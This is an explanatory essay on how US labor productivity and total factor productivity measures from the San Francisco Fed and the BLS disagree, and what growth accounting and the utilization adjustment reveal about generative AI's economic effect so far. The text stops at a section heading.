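# Reading conflicting productivity statistics for signs of AI's economic effect

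## What the three productivity measures say about AI, and why they disagree

Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to what it uses, and over decades its growth sets the pace at which incomes can rise. Since 2023 economists have had another reason to watch the American figures, because the first economy-wide effect of generative AI (software that produces text, code and images on request) ought to appear there. The figures currently disagree. *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) is a data page from the San Francisco Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, and was updated on August 10, 2026. It shows that business-sector labor productivity grew by about 2.0% over the four quarters to mid-2026, while total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.1%. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, TFP fell by 0.42%.

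Labor productivity is real (inflation-adjusted) output divided by hours worked. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor, with labor adjusted for changes in workers' skill and experience. Utilization-adjusted TFP growth also subtracts an estimate of the growth in utilization, which is how hard people work in each paid hour and how many hours a week machines run. TFP without this last adjustment is called "raw" TFP.

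A small firm makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a workshop pays for 1,000 hours a month and makes 1,000 chairs. In the first year it buys better saws, and output rises to 1,050 chairs with the same hours. Assume the new saws, valued at what such equipment normally earns, account for the whole increase. In the second year orders jump. The workshop hires nobody, but people work through their slack time and keep the saws running through lunch, and output rises by another 4%. In the third year the pace returns to normal, but the workshop reorders the steps so that no one has to wait for glue to dry, a change that by itself would raise output by 3%.

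| What the workshop does | Effect on output per hour | Effect on raw TFP | Effect on utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys better saws | +5% | 0 | 0 |
| Works staff and saws harder | +4% | +4% | 0 |
| Finds a better method | +3% | +3% | +3% |

When the rush ends, output per hour and raw TFP both lose the 4% they gained. The adjusted series never showed that gain, which is the reason for adjusting. But there is a risk in relying on the adjustment too heavily, because the San Francisco Fed can't observe effort directly and has to infer it. Whenever it overestimates the increase in effort, the adjustment removes some genuine improvement along with the effect of the rush.

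Over those four quarters, more capital per hour and a more skilled or experienced workforce added 0.9 points to labor productivity growth, the gap between labor productivity and raw TFP. An estimated rise in utilization added another 1.5 points, the gap between raw and adjusted TFP. Together these exceed the full 2.0% growth in labor productivity, so the remainder, adjusted TFP growth, is negative. Taken literally, that means businesses got worse at turning inputs into output. Noise in a single year's figures, output that the statistics miss, or too large an estimate of utilization all seem likelier than a real decline in American firms' know-how. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, does take the figure literally. He told a Chinese business outlet that the same equipment and workers were producing less, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*.

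AI could show up in any row of the table. A company that fills a building with AI servers is adding capital. One whose staff use a chatbot to drop a pointless step from their work has found a better method, which would show up in TFP. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the research organization RAND, adds that AI tools that lift weaker workers toward the level of stronger ones could show up as higher labor quality, and he warns that the lines between the channels are blurry. So even if adjusted TFP falls, AI could still be raising labor productivity through investment.

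Even professionals mix the measures up. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, compared headline labor productivity growth of 1.8% with a "cleaner" San Francisco Fed figure of 0.2%, and called both labor productivity. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series measures TFP, so the 0.2% excludes the contributions of both new capital and effort. The periods also differ, since the 1.8% is one quarter's growth at an annual rate and the 0.2% covers a year. Terms vary within the Fed too. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports TFP growth of 0.7% since 2023, but her TFP already excludes utilization, so her figure is comparable to the -0.42%, not the 1.1%.

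### From a better model to a published number

Several steps separate a more capable AI model from a higher productivity figure, and each takes time and can fail. A laboratory builds a model that can do something new. Firms and workers start using it and save time or money on some tasks. Most firms then have to merge jobs, drop steps or retrain people to turn those scattered savings into more output from the same inputs. Output rises or hours fall, and statistical agencies gather the records and publish the figures.

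*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper with most of its analysis from June 2026, finds that AI use is growing fast among both consumers and firms, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 that perhaps one firm in ten has worked out how to get large gains. He said that most have not used AI at scale, and that others have hired people to figure it out but have no extra output yet, which lowers their measured productivity. Furman also thinks that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so gains would continue even if the models stopped improving.

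Time savings on single tasks are the best documented step, and also the one people most often misjudge. Sytsma cites one study in which customer-service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and a 2025 study in which AI slowed experienced software developers on complex work while they believed it was speeding them up. Both studies used models well behind today's, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the gap between perceived and actual gains may remain. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed published a survey of about 750 executives whose perceived gains from AI exceeded what the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that result and a study of 200 employees at a technology company who saved time on their tasks but filled it with other work, took fewer breaks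 and in most cases worked longer. Output per hour rises in such a firm only if the value of its output grows faster than its hours.

In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026), the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson writes that to benefit from AI, companies have to train workers, redesign processes and restructure, which is slow. Standard accounts mostly record that effort as a cost without counting what it produces. This causes the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first understates and later overstates true productivity.

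Productivity statistics also arrive late and can be revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, 2026, puts labor productivity growth outside farming at an annual rate of 4.9% for July to September, up from the bureau's preliminary estimate of 3.6%. Industry data take even longer, and an analyst writing in July 2026 had them only through 2024.

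Productivity data give late evidence about deployment (the use of AI in actual production) and almost no direct evidence about capability (what the models can do). In their Federal Reserve Board paper, Carollo and colleagues cite AI's resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move, as an example of AI speeding up research, yet they judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. These claims are consistent because a proof adds almost nothing to measured output in the quarter somebody finds it. Frey expects AI's productivity gains to disappoint, but he says explicitly that weak technology is not his reason. A forecaster who wants to know how good the models are should look at tests of the models. Flat productivity would start to be evidence about capability only after years of heavy use.

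### A general-purpose technology

The usual reason to expect much from this chain is that AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The standard examples are the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer. Carollo and colleagues think AI already meets all three criteria, because adoption is high and rising, the core models keep getting better, and related products such as coding assistants and specialized chips are developing quickly. A year earlier, Sytsma said only that AI could eventually qualify. According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two.

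Sytsma recounts that electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced steam engines with electric motors and left everything else where it was. The gains came when factories changed their layouts, since distributed power allowed machines to be placed wherever they were needed.

The general-purpose view is compatible with almost any early productivity figure, since a rise can mean the gains have started and a flat figure can mean firms are still reorganizing. The first several years of data are therefore weak evidence either way, and forecasters have reason to be suspicious of anyone who cites the electric motor as proof that a boom is coming. The same goes for comparisons in which AI falls short. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, delivered on November 12, 2026,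 the president of the San Francisco Fed showed a chart of labor productivity growth as a ten-year moving average, on which electrification produced a long boom and the internet a smaller one, and remarked that AI did not yet look "quite there" (Daly, 2026). A ten-year average ending in 2026 consists mostly of years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it could hardly have shown an AI boom.

### Two readings of the same pickup

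Almost everybody accepts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate that labor productivity grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle. Output grew at a healthy rate, and the disagreement is about why hours hardly grew.

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, thinks AI's productivity gains have begun. He made the case in February 2026, after a revision cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept expanding. Fewer workers for the same output means more output per worker, and he put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thinks the economy is moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", but cautions that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend (Ma, *One of Stanford's original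 AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026). Some industry evidence also suggests gains from AI. Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole (FRED Blog, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, 2026). Firms discussing productivity on earnings calls also refer to AI more and more, though its effects are not clear in aggregate data (St. Louis Fed, *AI and Productivity*, 2026).

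Philip Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), explains the same slow growth in hours differently. Output per hour can rise without new technology when firms make the same amount with fewer hours. During the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they needed because they expected demand to return, and Luck argues that they have since let that surplus shrink. He finds that hours growth later slowed most in the industries that over-retained workers most through 2021, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicts the slowdown. If he is right, the productivity gains are a one-time adjustment and will stop.

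Timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The pickup began around mid-2022, when, as Syverson points out, AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. He suggests another possible cause, the jump in new business formation and job-switching during the pandemic, which has nothing to do with AI and need not be temporary. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the recent rise probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

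Neither side has settled the question. Luck's industry test of productivity stops in 2024, and Syverson finds that AI-related investment became unmistakable in the national figures only by 2025. Firms also have a limited number of surplus workers, so the longer output per hour keeps growing at this rate, the less of that growth can come from running down surplus staff. The 2.4% rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026 slightly weakens that explanation. Brynjolfsson infers AI's effect from a gap between output and jobs, but anything that lets firms grow without hiring would open the same gap. Furman's view falls between the two. He told 冯 in July 2026 that AI had surely helped and had perhaps contributed half a percentage point in total since 2019. Spread over the years since 2023, that is about 0.15 points a year, a small part of the pickup.

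### What a forecaster has to find out

Whether the pickup is real, whether it will last and whether AI caused it are separate questions, though people tend to answer them together. More business formation could produce a real and lasting pickup that AI didn't cause. A data-center boom could produce a real pickup that AI did cause but that fades when the building stops. Li frames the issue as a choice between lasting benefits from AI investment and a temporary boost from capital investment and utilization. The data-center case fits neither option, since much of the capital investment is AI investment.

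Whether the US appears to be in a period of fast productivity growth can depend on the measure used. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into stretches of fast and slow growth. With data through the end of 2025, the model puts the probability that the US is in a fast stretch at about 57% using labor productivity and 21% using utilization-adjusted TFP.

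Which of the three matters most depends on what the forecast is for. The Congressional Budget Office, which projects federal revenue, mainly needs to know whether the pickup will last, because the Treasury collects the money whatever the cause. Luck cites the office's published estimates that a sustained change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion. Someone judging how far AI has entered production mainly needs to know the cause, which is the hardest of the three to determine from an economy-wide total.

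## Splitting labor productivity growth into its parts

Economists separate the effect of new equipment from everything else with a method called growth accounting. It starts from a simple model in which output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, hours worked $H$, the average quality of those hours $Q$ (skill and experience), and a term $A$ for whatever the other three leave out:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}(QH)^{1-\alpha}$$

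If capital grows by 1% and nothing else changes, output grows by $\alpha$ percent. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, so statisticians assume that competition pays each input roughly what it adds to output. On that assumption $\alpha$ equals capital's share of income, which is about 0.4 in American business. In growth rates, written $g$, the model becomes

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\,g_K + (1-\alpha)(g_H + g_Q)$$

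and subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives

$$g_Y - g_H = \alpha\,(g_K - g_H) + (1-\alpha)\,g_Q + g_A$$

The left side is labor productivity growth. On the right, capital deepening is capital's share times the growth of capital per hour, the contribution of labor composition is labor's share times the growth of labor quality, and $g_A$ is raw TFP growth. Because $g_A$ is calculated as a remainder, it includes any errors in output, hours, capital and $\alpha$, along with any real improvement in how firms work.

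### The four quarters to mid-2026

The latest San Francisco Fed table, dated August 10, 2026, covers the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It lists output, labor productivity, capital input, both kinds of TFP and utilization. The other rows below are calculated from these. Growth in hours is output growth minus labor productivity growth, and labor composition is the remainder in the identity.

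The capital share of 0.4 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity – 2025*, an annual release dated March 19, 2026. It attributes 0.9 percentage points of labor productivity growth in 2025 to a 2.3% rise in capital per hour, which implies a share of 0.39.

| Annualized growth, % | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.82 | 2.24 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 2.4 |
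| Hours | 0.27 | -0.09 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Capital input | 2.94 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 3.19 | 3.0 |
| Capital per hour | 2.67 | 2.97 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 2.6 |
| **Labor productivity** | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| Capital deepening (0.4 × capital per hour) | 1.07 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| Labor composition (left over) | -0.04 | 0.12 | -0.90 | 0.41 | -0.1 |
| Raw TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | -0.34 | 1.1 |
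| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35 | 0.30 | -2.13 | -2.19 | -0.4 |

Capital deepening accounts for the whole 0.9-point gap between labor productivity and raw TFP. A slightly lower capital share of 0.36 would give a capital term of 0.94 and leave almost nothing for labor composition. Either way, changes in workforce skill contributed about zero over the year. The labor composition term of -0.90 in the first quarter of 2026 is probably noise in the survey data, since it would mean that the average skill of American workers fell at a rate of 1.5% a year for three months and then partly recovered.

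Capital deepening adds between 0.8 and 1.2 points in every quarter, while raw TFP growth swings from 3.5% to -0.3%. The stock of buildings, machines and software changes little in a quarter because it is large compared with what firms add in three months. Almost any surprise in a quarterly labor productivity release therefore ends up in TFP. A quarter of fast productivity growth is weak evidence that firms became more efficient, since they may just have been busier.

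The same arithmetic gives a guess at the next update. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, business-sector output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and hours rose 0.2%. If capital input grew by about 3%, capital per hour rose about 2.8% and contributed about 1.1 points. That leaves roughly 1.3 points for raw TFP and labor composition together, a little more than in the August table. The adjusted figure would stay negative only if estimated utilization again added more than about 1.3 points.

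### The whole period since early 2023

Li applies the same split to a longer period, so single quarters matter less. Business-sector output per hour grew 2.5% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. Capital and utilization together contributed 1.3 points, and the residual contributed 0.7. Labor composition, the only other term, must account for the remaining 0.5 points.

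Her comparison with 2005–2022 is more informative than the current figures alone. In those years labor productivity grew 1.5% a year and the residual 0.5%, while capital and utilization contributed around 0.7 points, a little over half of what they do now. Labor productivity growth has since picked up by one point, of which capital and utilization account for about 0.6 and the residual for 0.2. In the computer boom of 1996–2004, labor productivity grew 3.3% a year, and the residual accounted for 2 points of that. If the current pickup is an AI boom, the residual has so far made up a much smaller share of growth than it did then.

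Li reports capital and utilization as one number, but Sytsma's estimates allow a rough separation. (Like Li, he calls his residual TFP although it already excludes utilization, which he mentions only in a chart note.) He puts capital deepening at about 0.9 points a year from 2023 to mid-2025. If that held through mid-2026, utilization contributed about 0.4 points a year over Li's period, and raw TFP grew about 1.1% a year, the same as in the latest four quarters. By this estimate, raw TFP growth has been fairly steady, and the drop in utilization-adjusted growth from 0.7% to -0.4% comes almost entirely from a larger utilization estimate. These calculations mix versions of the data, so they could easily be off by a few tenths of a point.

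### The government's own annual estimate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a separate TFP series once a year, with no utilization adjustment. In that series, TFP in private business outside farming grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, while labor productivity grew 3.0% and then 2.2%. Capital deepening contributed 1.1 points in 2024 and 0.9 in 2025, and labor composition contributed 0.3 and then 0.4. Slower TFP growth therefore accounted for most of the slowdown in labor productivity growth in 2025.

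| Source | Sector | Period | Residual growth | Utilization removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Fed, raw | Business | Year to 2026 Q2 | 1.1% | No |
| San Francisco Fed, adjusted | Business | Year to 2026 Q2 | -0.4% | Yes |
| Li | Business | 2023 Q1 to 2026 Q2, per year | 0.7% | Yes |
| BLS | Private nonfarm business | 2024 | 1.5% | No |
| BLS | Private nonfarm business | 2025 | 0.8% | No |

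Differences in sector coverage explain little of the spread. BLS excludes government enterprises from its TFP series but includes them in its quarterly labor productivity series. Its broader TFP measure, which includes farms, grew 1.6% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, nearly the same as the narrower measure. Timing matters more, because the BLS figure for 2025 compares that year's average with 2024's, which gives the very strong third quarter of 2025 less weight than it has in the San Francisco Fed's four-quarter figure.

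The two institutions also define output differently. BLS starts from gross domestic product (GDP) and removes the sectors it does not cover. Matthew Klein, who writes the economics newsletter *The Overshoot*, points out that the San Francisco Fed's "real business output" is close to both GDP and the BLS measure but conceptually distinct from them. Definitions can greatly affect measured productivity growth. In the December release, productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, against 2.4% for business as a whole. That gap probably reflects how statisticians measure each sector's output more than corporations pulling ahead of other businesses.

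For tracking AI, the omissions in these series are a bigger problem than the differences between them. BLS excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and households from business output, so if AI makes a public school or a nonprofit hospital more efficient, these statistics don't include the gain. Li lists education among the sectors with the highest AI adoption, and much of American education is public or nonprofit.

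### How capital growth can fall while capital deepening rises

Philip Luck's analysis for CSIS seems to contradict the claim that capital has contributed more. He finds that capital input grew more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, which he considers hard to reconcile with large investment in labor-saving technology unless the statistics badly mismeasure intangible capital. Sytsma, using the San Francisco Fed's data, finds that capital deepening rose from about 0.3 points a year in the 2010s to 0.9.

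Both can be right, because the identity contains capital *per hour*. Luck estimates that growth in labor input slowed by 1.3 points a year. Suppose, with otherwise made-up numbers, that growth in hours slowed from 1.8% to 0.5% while growth in capital slipped from 3.0% to 2.7%. Growth in capital per hour would then rise from 1.2% to 2.2% a year, and the contribution of capital deepening would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 points, even though firms were adding capital more slowly.

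Slower hiring alone can raise capital deepening, so a rise doesn't prove an investment boom. Slower hiring probably explains much of the rise that Sytsma reports. Whether capital growth fell at all depends on the baseline. In the BLS accounts, capital input grew 2.4% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.6% a year from 2019 to 2025, so it sped up slightly relative to that longer period. The San Francisco Fed's figure for the most recent quarter is higher still, at 3.2%.

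Luck also argues that the slowdown in labor input is large enough to account for the entire pickup in TFP, which leaves his technology residual slightly negative. This goes beyond standard growth accounting. The growth-accounting identity already subtracts the contribution of hours, so fewer hours can't raise TFP by themselves. Measured TFP rose because output kept growing at its old pace when hours did not. Luck's industry evidence suggests this happened because firms had surplus staff, but the economy-wide identity can't be used to check this. If the missing workers had been fully busy, the same numbers would mean that the remaining workers really had become more productive.

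### Where AI enters the identity

Statisticians count a data center, the chips inside it and purchased software as capital. To add up such different assets, they estimate what each would cost to rent for a year, which depends on the return investors need and how fast the asset loses value. If a company buys servers for $10 million that are worth $7 million a year later, and the money could have earned $1 million elsewhere, a year's use of the servers costs $4 million.

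If the servers add 4 million dollars to the economy's output that year, the whole gain is capital deepening and TFP does not change. If they add 6 million, the extra 2 million is TFP growth. If they sit in a warehouse because they have no electricity yet, output does not rise, but statisticians still expect 4 million from them, so measured TFP falls by that amount. When the company switches them on, output jumps with no new capital and measured TFP recovers, which looks like a technological advance even though the servers are the same.

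A building worth 10 million dollars that loses 3% of its value a year would cost about 1.3 million a year to use. Per dollar, fast-aging chips therefore add about three times as much to capital input as the building around them, and they have to produce three times as much to avoid dragging TFP down. In its preliminary estimate for 2025, BLS sorted capital into six broad types instead of the 90 it uses for earlier years, so servers share a category with delivery trucks. If firms shifted their spending toward chips in 2025, the preliminary figures understate the growth of capital and overstate TFP growth. The final TFP figure for 2025 could well be below 0.8%.

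An imported AI server adds to American capital input when it arrives, but not to American output. Any extra output has to come later, from using the server. Economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (October 29, 2026) that AI investment contributed a lot to third-quarter growth, but that the contribution was more modest after subtracting imports, since much of the spending went on foreign goods.

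That is also why popular estimates of AI's "contribution to GDP growth" don't fit this identity. Sytsma cites one from 2025 in which AI-related investment accounted for more of GDP growth than all consumer spending did. Such estimates count spending on AI equipment as part of demand, while capital deepening counts the services the equipment provides once installed. Data center construction can add a lot to GDP in a year when it adds little to output per hour, because the builders' hours rise along with their output.

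Most firms using AI don't own any servers. They pay a subscription, and the capital sits on a cloud company's books. This may explain why the Atlanta Fed's March 2026 survey of executives looks at odds with the national figures. According to a note by the Canadian bank BMO, most of the productivity gains in the survey came through higher revenue-based TFP, with a smaller part from added capital. A law firm with a chatbot subscription would see that pattern, but across the economy the same gain might be mostly a return on a cloud company's data center. The survey is weak evidence that AI has raised TFP nationally, because revenue-based TFP also rises when a firm raises its prices, and executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could find in revenue.

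### How much of the recent capital deepening is AI

The US national accounts have no line item for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, so analysts have to piece it together from other categories. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace how AI investment, especially in data centers, enters the accounts.

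The most detailed official data end in 2024. Capital input grew 2.7% that year. Information-processing equipment, which includes servers, contributed 0.3 percentage points of that growth, down from 0.5 in 2019, while research and development contributed 0.7 and software about 0.8. Multiplied by capital's share, these contributions come to only about 0.1 points of labor productivity growth for information-processing equipment and about 0.3 for software, much of which had nothing to do with AI. AI hardware therefore can't have caused most of the capital deepening through 2024.

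Capital growth has picked up since then. An older version of the San Francisco Fed table shows capital input growing 2.6% on average over the four quarters of 2023, and the current version shows 3.0% in the year to mid-2026 and 3.2% in the latest quarter. At a capital share of 0.4, that acceleration adds roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points to annual labor productivity growth. This is a crude estimate of AI's contribution through capital, because the figures come from different versions of the table and because AI spending may have crowded out other investment, which would make the true contribution higher. Dollar totals don't help much either. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of some data center inputs, such as memory chips, have risen, so part of the growth in spending bought no extra capital.

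### Low TFP does not mean low deployment

If every American firm used AI for a tenth of its work, output per hour would rise, perhaps by a lot. But TFP would not change if AI companies charged exactly what the service was worth and that price just covered the cost of servers, software and power, because the gain would be no larger than the cost of the capital that produced it. A forecaster looking only at TFP would then see no sign that anyone was using AI. TFP grows when AI is worth more to the economy than it costs to supply, for example because users find better ways to apply it or competition pushes prices below its value to them.

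In a note dated July 17, Federal Reserve staff economists (2026) draw a similar distinction. They propose indicators for telling whether AI's effects are still concentrated in investment-led growth or have begun to transform the labor market and productivity. So far they see limited signs of a broad transformation. In the decomposition used here, the capital term should respond first and the residual later.

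Capital that firms install before they can use it could also be lowering measured TFP now, though probably not by much. To lower it by 0.4 points, idle assets would have to make up one percentage point of capital input growth, a third of the total. Some data centers surely are waiting for power or equipment. Others do work that brings in no revenue yet, since AI laboratories use computing capacity for research and training new models as well as serving customers. But data centers are unlikely to account for a third of all growth in American business capital, and the utilization estimate, which takes 1.5 points out of TFP, affects the adjusted figure far more.

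The result also depends on the capital share. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series doesn't correct for imperfect competition, so if part of what it counts as capital's income is profit from market power, it gives capital too much weight. Lowering the share from 0.4 to 0.3 would cut capital deepening over the last four quarters from 1.0 to 0.8 points, a drop of about 0.3 before rounding, and raise TFP growth by the same amount. This problem may be growing. Labor's share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and nobody knows how much of the difference is a return on machines.

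### The capital that TFP brings later

Capital deepening and TFP are less independent than a table with separate rows suggests. When firms find better methods, each machine earns more, so they buy more machines until the return falls back to normal. Over long periods capital tends to grow about as fast as output. Setting $g_K = g_Y$ in the identity and solving for labor productivity growth gives

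$$g_Y - g_H = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha} + g_Q$$

In the long run, then, labor productivity grows by TFP growth divided by labor's share, plus the growth in labor quality. With a labor share of 0.6, one point of TFP growth eventually yields about 1.7 points of labor productivity growth. (The 52.7% figure is too low for this purpose, because it divides pay by all output, while the TFP accounts first take out most taxes such as excise duties.)

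BLS puts the long-run growth of labor quality at 0.5% a year. Using that figure, the formula gives labor productivity growth of 1.3% a year for 2005–2022, when Li's residual grew 0.5%. The actual rate was 1.5%. For 1996–2004 it gives 3.8%, against an actual 3.3%. The formula is a rule of thumb, and one reason it misses is that falling computer prices let real capital grow faster than output for years. Applied to the present, a residual of 0.7% implies that labor productivity growth will settle at about 1.7%, well below the recent 2.5%, while raw TFP growth of 1.1% implies about 2.3%. Whether the pickup can last therefore depends mostly on whether the utilization adjustment is right. The latest figure of -0.4% would imply slightly falling productivity for decades, which nobody expects, so there is good reason not to extrapolate from one year.

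A forecaster can also watch how fast capital grows compared with output. In the BLS accounts, capital grew 0.7 points a year faster than output in both 1990–2000 and 2000–2007, a stretch that includes the internet build-out. From 2019 to 2025 it grew no faster than output. Over the latest four quarters of San Francisco Fed data, the gap was 0.6 points, nearly as large as in the internet years, so American businesses have only recently started to accumulate capital faster than they expand output. Firms do that when they expect the investment to pay off later. If it does, TFP will rise and justify the capital already in place. If it doesn't, returns will fall, firms will cut back, and the roughly one point a year that capital deepening now adds to labor productivity growth will shrink.

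## Testing the utilization adjustment

The San Francisco Fed estimates that utilization rose about 1.5% over the four quarters to mid-2026, which turns raw TFP growth of 1.1% into a fall of 0.4%. The Fed doesn't measure utilization directly but infers it from a formula whose main input is the average hours worked per employee in each industry. The accuracy of the adjusted series therefore depends on how well the length of the workweek reflects how hard firms are running.

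### How the formula works

Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, worked out the method that the bank still follows. They start from a firm that can't quickly change how many people it employs or how many machines it owns, because hiring and installing cost money. It can change at once how long each person works, how hard people work in each hour, and how many hours a week the machines run. Each of these gets more expensive the further the firm pushes it. Long days bring overtime pay, people want some reward for harder work, and running machines at night means paying a shift premium. (If hiring were free, the firm would simply hire, so the argument needs hiring to be costly.)

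When orders jump, the cheapest way for a firm to fill them is to increase hours, effort and machine time together, since increasing only one would soon make it much more expensive than the others. Payroll surveys record hours per worker but not effort or machine time. Because all three rise and fall together, hours per worker can stand in for the other two.

In symbols, raw TFP growth $g_A$ is the sum of growth in technology, $g_T$, and growth in utilization, $g_U$. Utilization growth combines growth in the capital workweek $v$ and in effort $e$, weighted by the income shares of capital and labor:

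$$g_A = g_T + g_U, \qquad g_U = \alpha\,g_v + (1-\alpha)\,g_e$$

Let $h$ be hours per worker. Minimizing the firm's costs gives $g_e = \zeta\,g_h$ and $g_v = (\eta/\omega)\,g_h$, so

$$g_U = \left[(1-\alpha)\,\zeta + \alpha\,\frac{\eta}{\omega}\right] g_h$$

Here $\zeta$ is the percentage by which effort rises when hours per worker rise by 1%. The other two terms measure how quickly extra hours ($\eta$) and extra machine time ($\omega$) become more expensive as the firm uses more of them. The adjustment uses only the number in brackets, so there is no need to estimate the three separately.

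To find that number, Basu and colleagues estimated this equation for each industry $i$:

$$g_{Y_i} = c_i + \gamma_i\,g_{X_i} + \beta_i\,g_{h_i} + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is the industry's paid inputs of capital, labor and materials, weighted by cost, and $\gamma_i$ is its returns to scale (how much output grows when all inputs grow by 1%). $X_i$ already includes paid hours, so $\beta_i$ measures only the output beyond what the longer hours would produce by themselves. The industry's technology growth is the constant plus the residual.

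A simple regression would give the wrong answer, because better technology changes how long people work. The three economists therefore used only the movements in inputs that followed oil price increases, growth in defense spending and monetary policy surprises, none of which should affect technology. Their data covered 29 industries from 1949 to 1996, and they estimated one $\beta$ for each of three groups of industries.

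| Industry group | Coefficient on hours per worker | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable manufacturing | 1.34 | 0.22 | 0.90 to 1.78 |
| Non-durable manufacturing | 2.13 | 0.38 | 1.37 to 2.89 |
| Everything else | 0.64 | 0.34 | -0.04 to 1.32 |

The weak spot is the last row. It includes trade, finance and services, where most Americans work, and its range includes zero.

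Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, turned this into the quarterly series. He takes hours per worker in each industry from the government's monthly employment report, removes the trend, multiplies by the industry's coefficient and adds up the results:

$$g_U = \sum_i w_i\,\beta_i\,g_{h_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the industry's share of value added (output minus purchased materials) divided by one minus the share of materials in its costs. The division converts a coefficient for total output into one for value added. If an industry produces 10% of value added, materials make up half its costs, and its coefficient is 1.34, a 1% rise in its hours per worker above trend raises business-sector utilization by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 × 1.34, or about 0.27%.

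The adjustment can also raise productivity growth. An older version of the San Francisco Fed table shows estimated utilization falling by 0.5% over 2023, so the adjustment raised TFP growth from 0.3% to 0.8%.

### What the quarterly series leaves out

The annual method also corrects for imperfect competition and for reallocation, which is the effect of moving workers and capital between industries where they add different amounts to output. Fernald omits both corrections because the detailed industry data come out only once a year, with a long delay.

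These omissions matter. In the annual data, TFP adjusted only for utilization had a correlation of -0.3 with hours worked, and also correcting for reallocation changed it to -0.48. Reallocation could matter now if the AI boom is drawing people and money into industries with unusually high markups, such as chip design. Measured TFP would then rise even if no industry became more productive, so the utilization-adjusted series would overstate the improvement.

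Ignoring profits understates TFP growth when capital grows faster than other inputs. Comin, Quintana Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *A New Measure of Utilization-adjusted TFP Growth*, allowed for profits and put American TFP growth at 0.76% a year from 1988 to 2020, 0.12 points higher than the standard methods give. This difference is small next to the 1.5 points that depend on the utilization estimate.

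### Does a 1.5% rise fit the hours data?

A rough calculation gives some reason for doubt. If materials make up 60% of costs in manufacturing and 40% elsewhere, and manufacturing produces 15% of business value added, the coefficients in the table imply that a 1% rise in hours per worker in every industry would raise estimated utilization by about 1.5%. The latest estimate therefore implies that hours per worker rose about 1% relative to trend, or roughly 20 minutes on a 34-hour week.

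Total hours in the business sector rose only 0.4% over that year. If hours per worker rose 1%, the number of workers must have fallen by about 0.6%, but Li described employment growth in September 2026 as modest, not negative. The figures could still be consistent if workweeks lengthened mainly in manufacturing, where the coefficients are large, or if the trend in hours per worker was falling, so that flat hours counted as a rise. The two kinds of hours data also come from different releases. Still, the estimate probably does not mean that workweeks lengthened across the American economy.

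### When longer hours don't mean harder work

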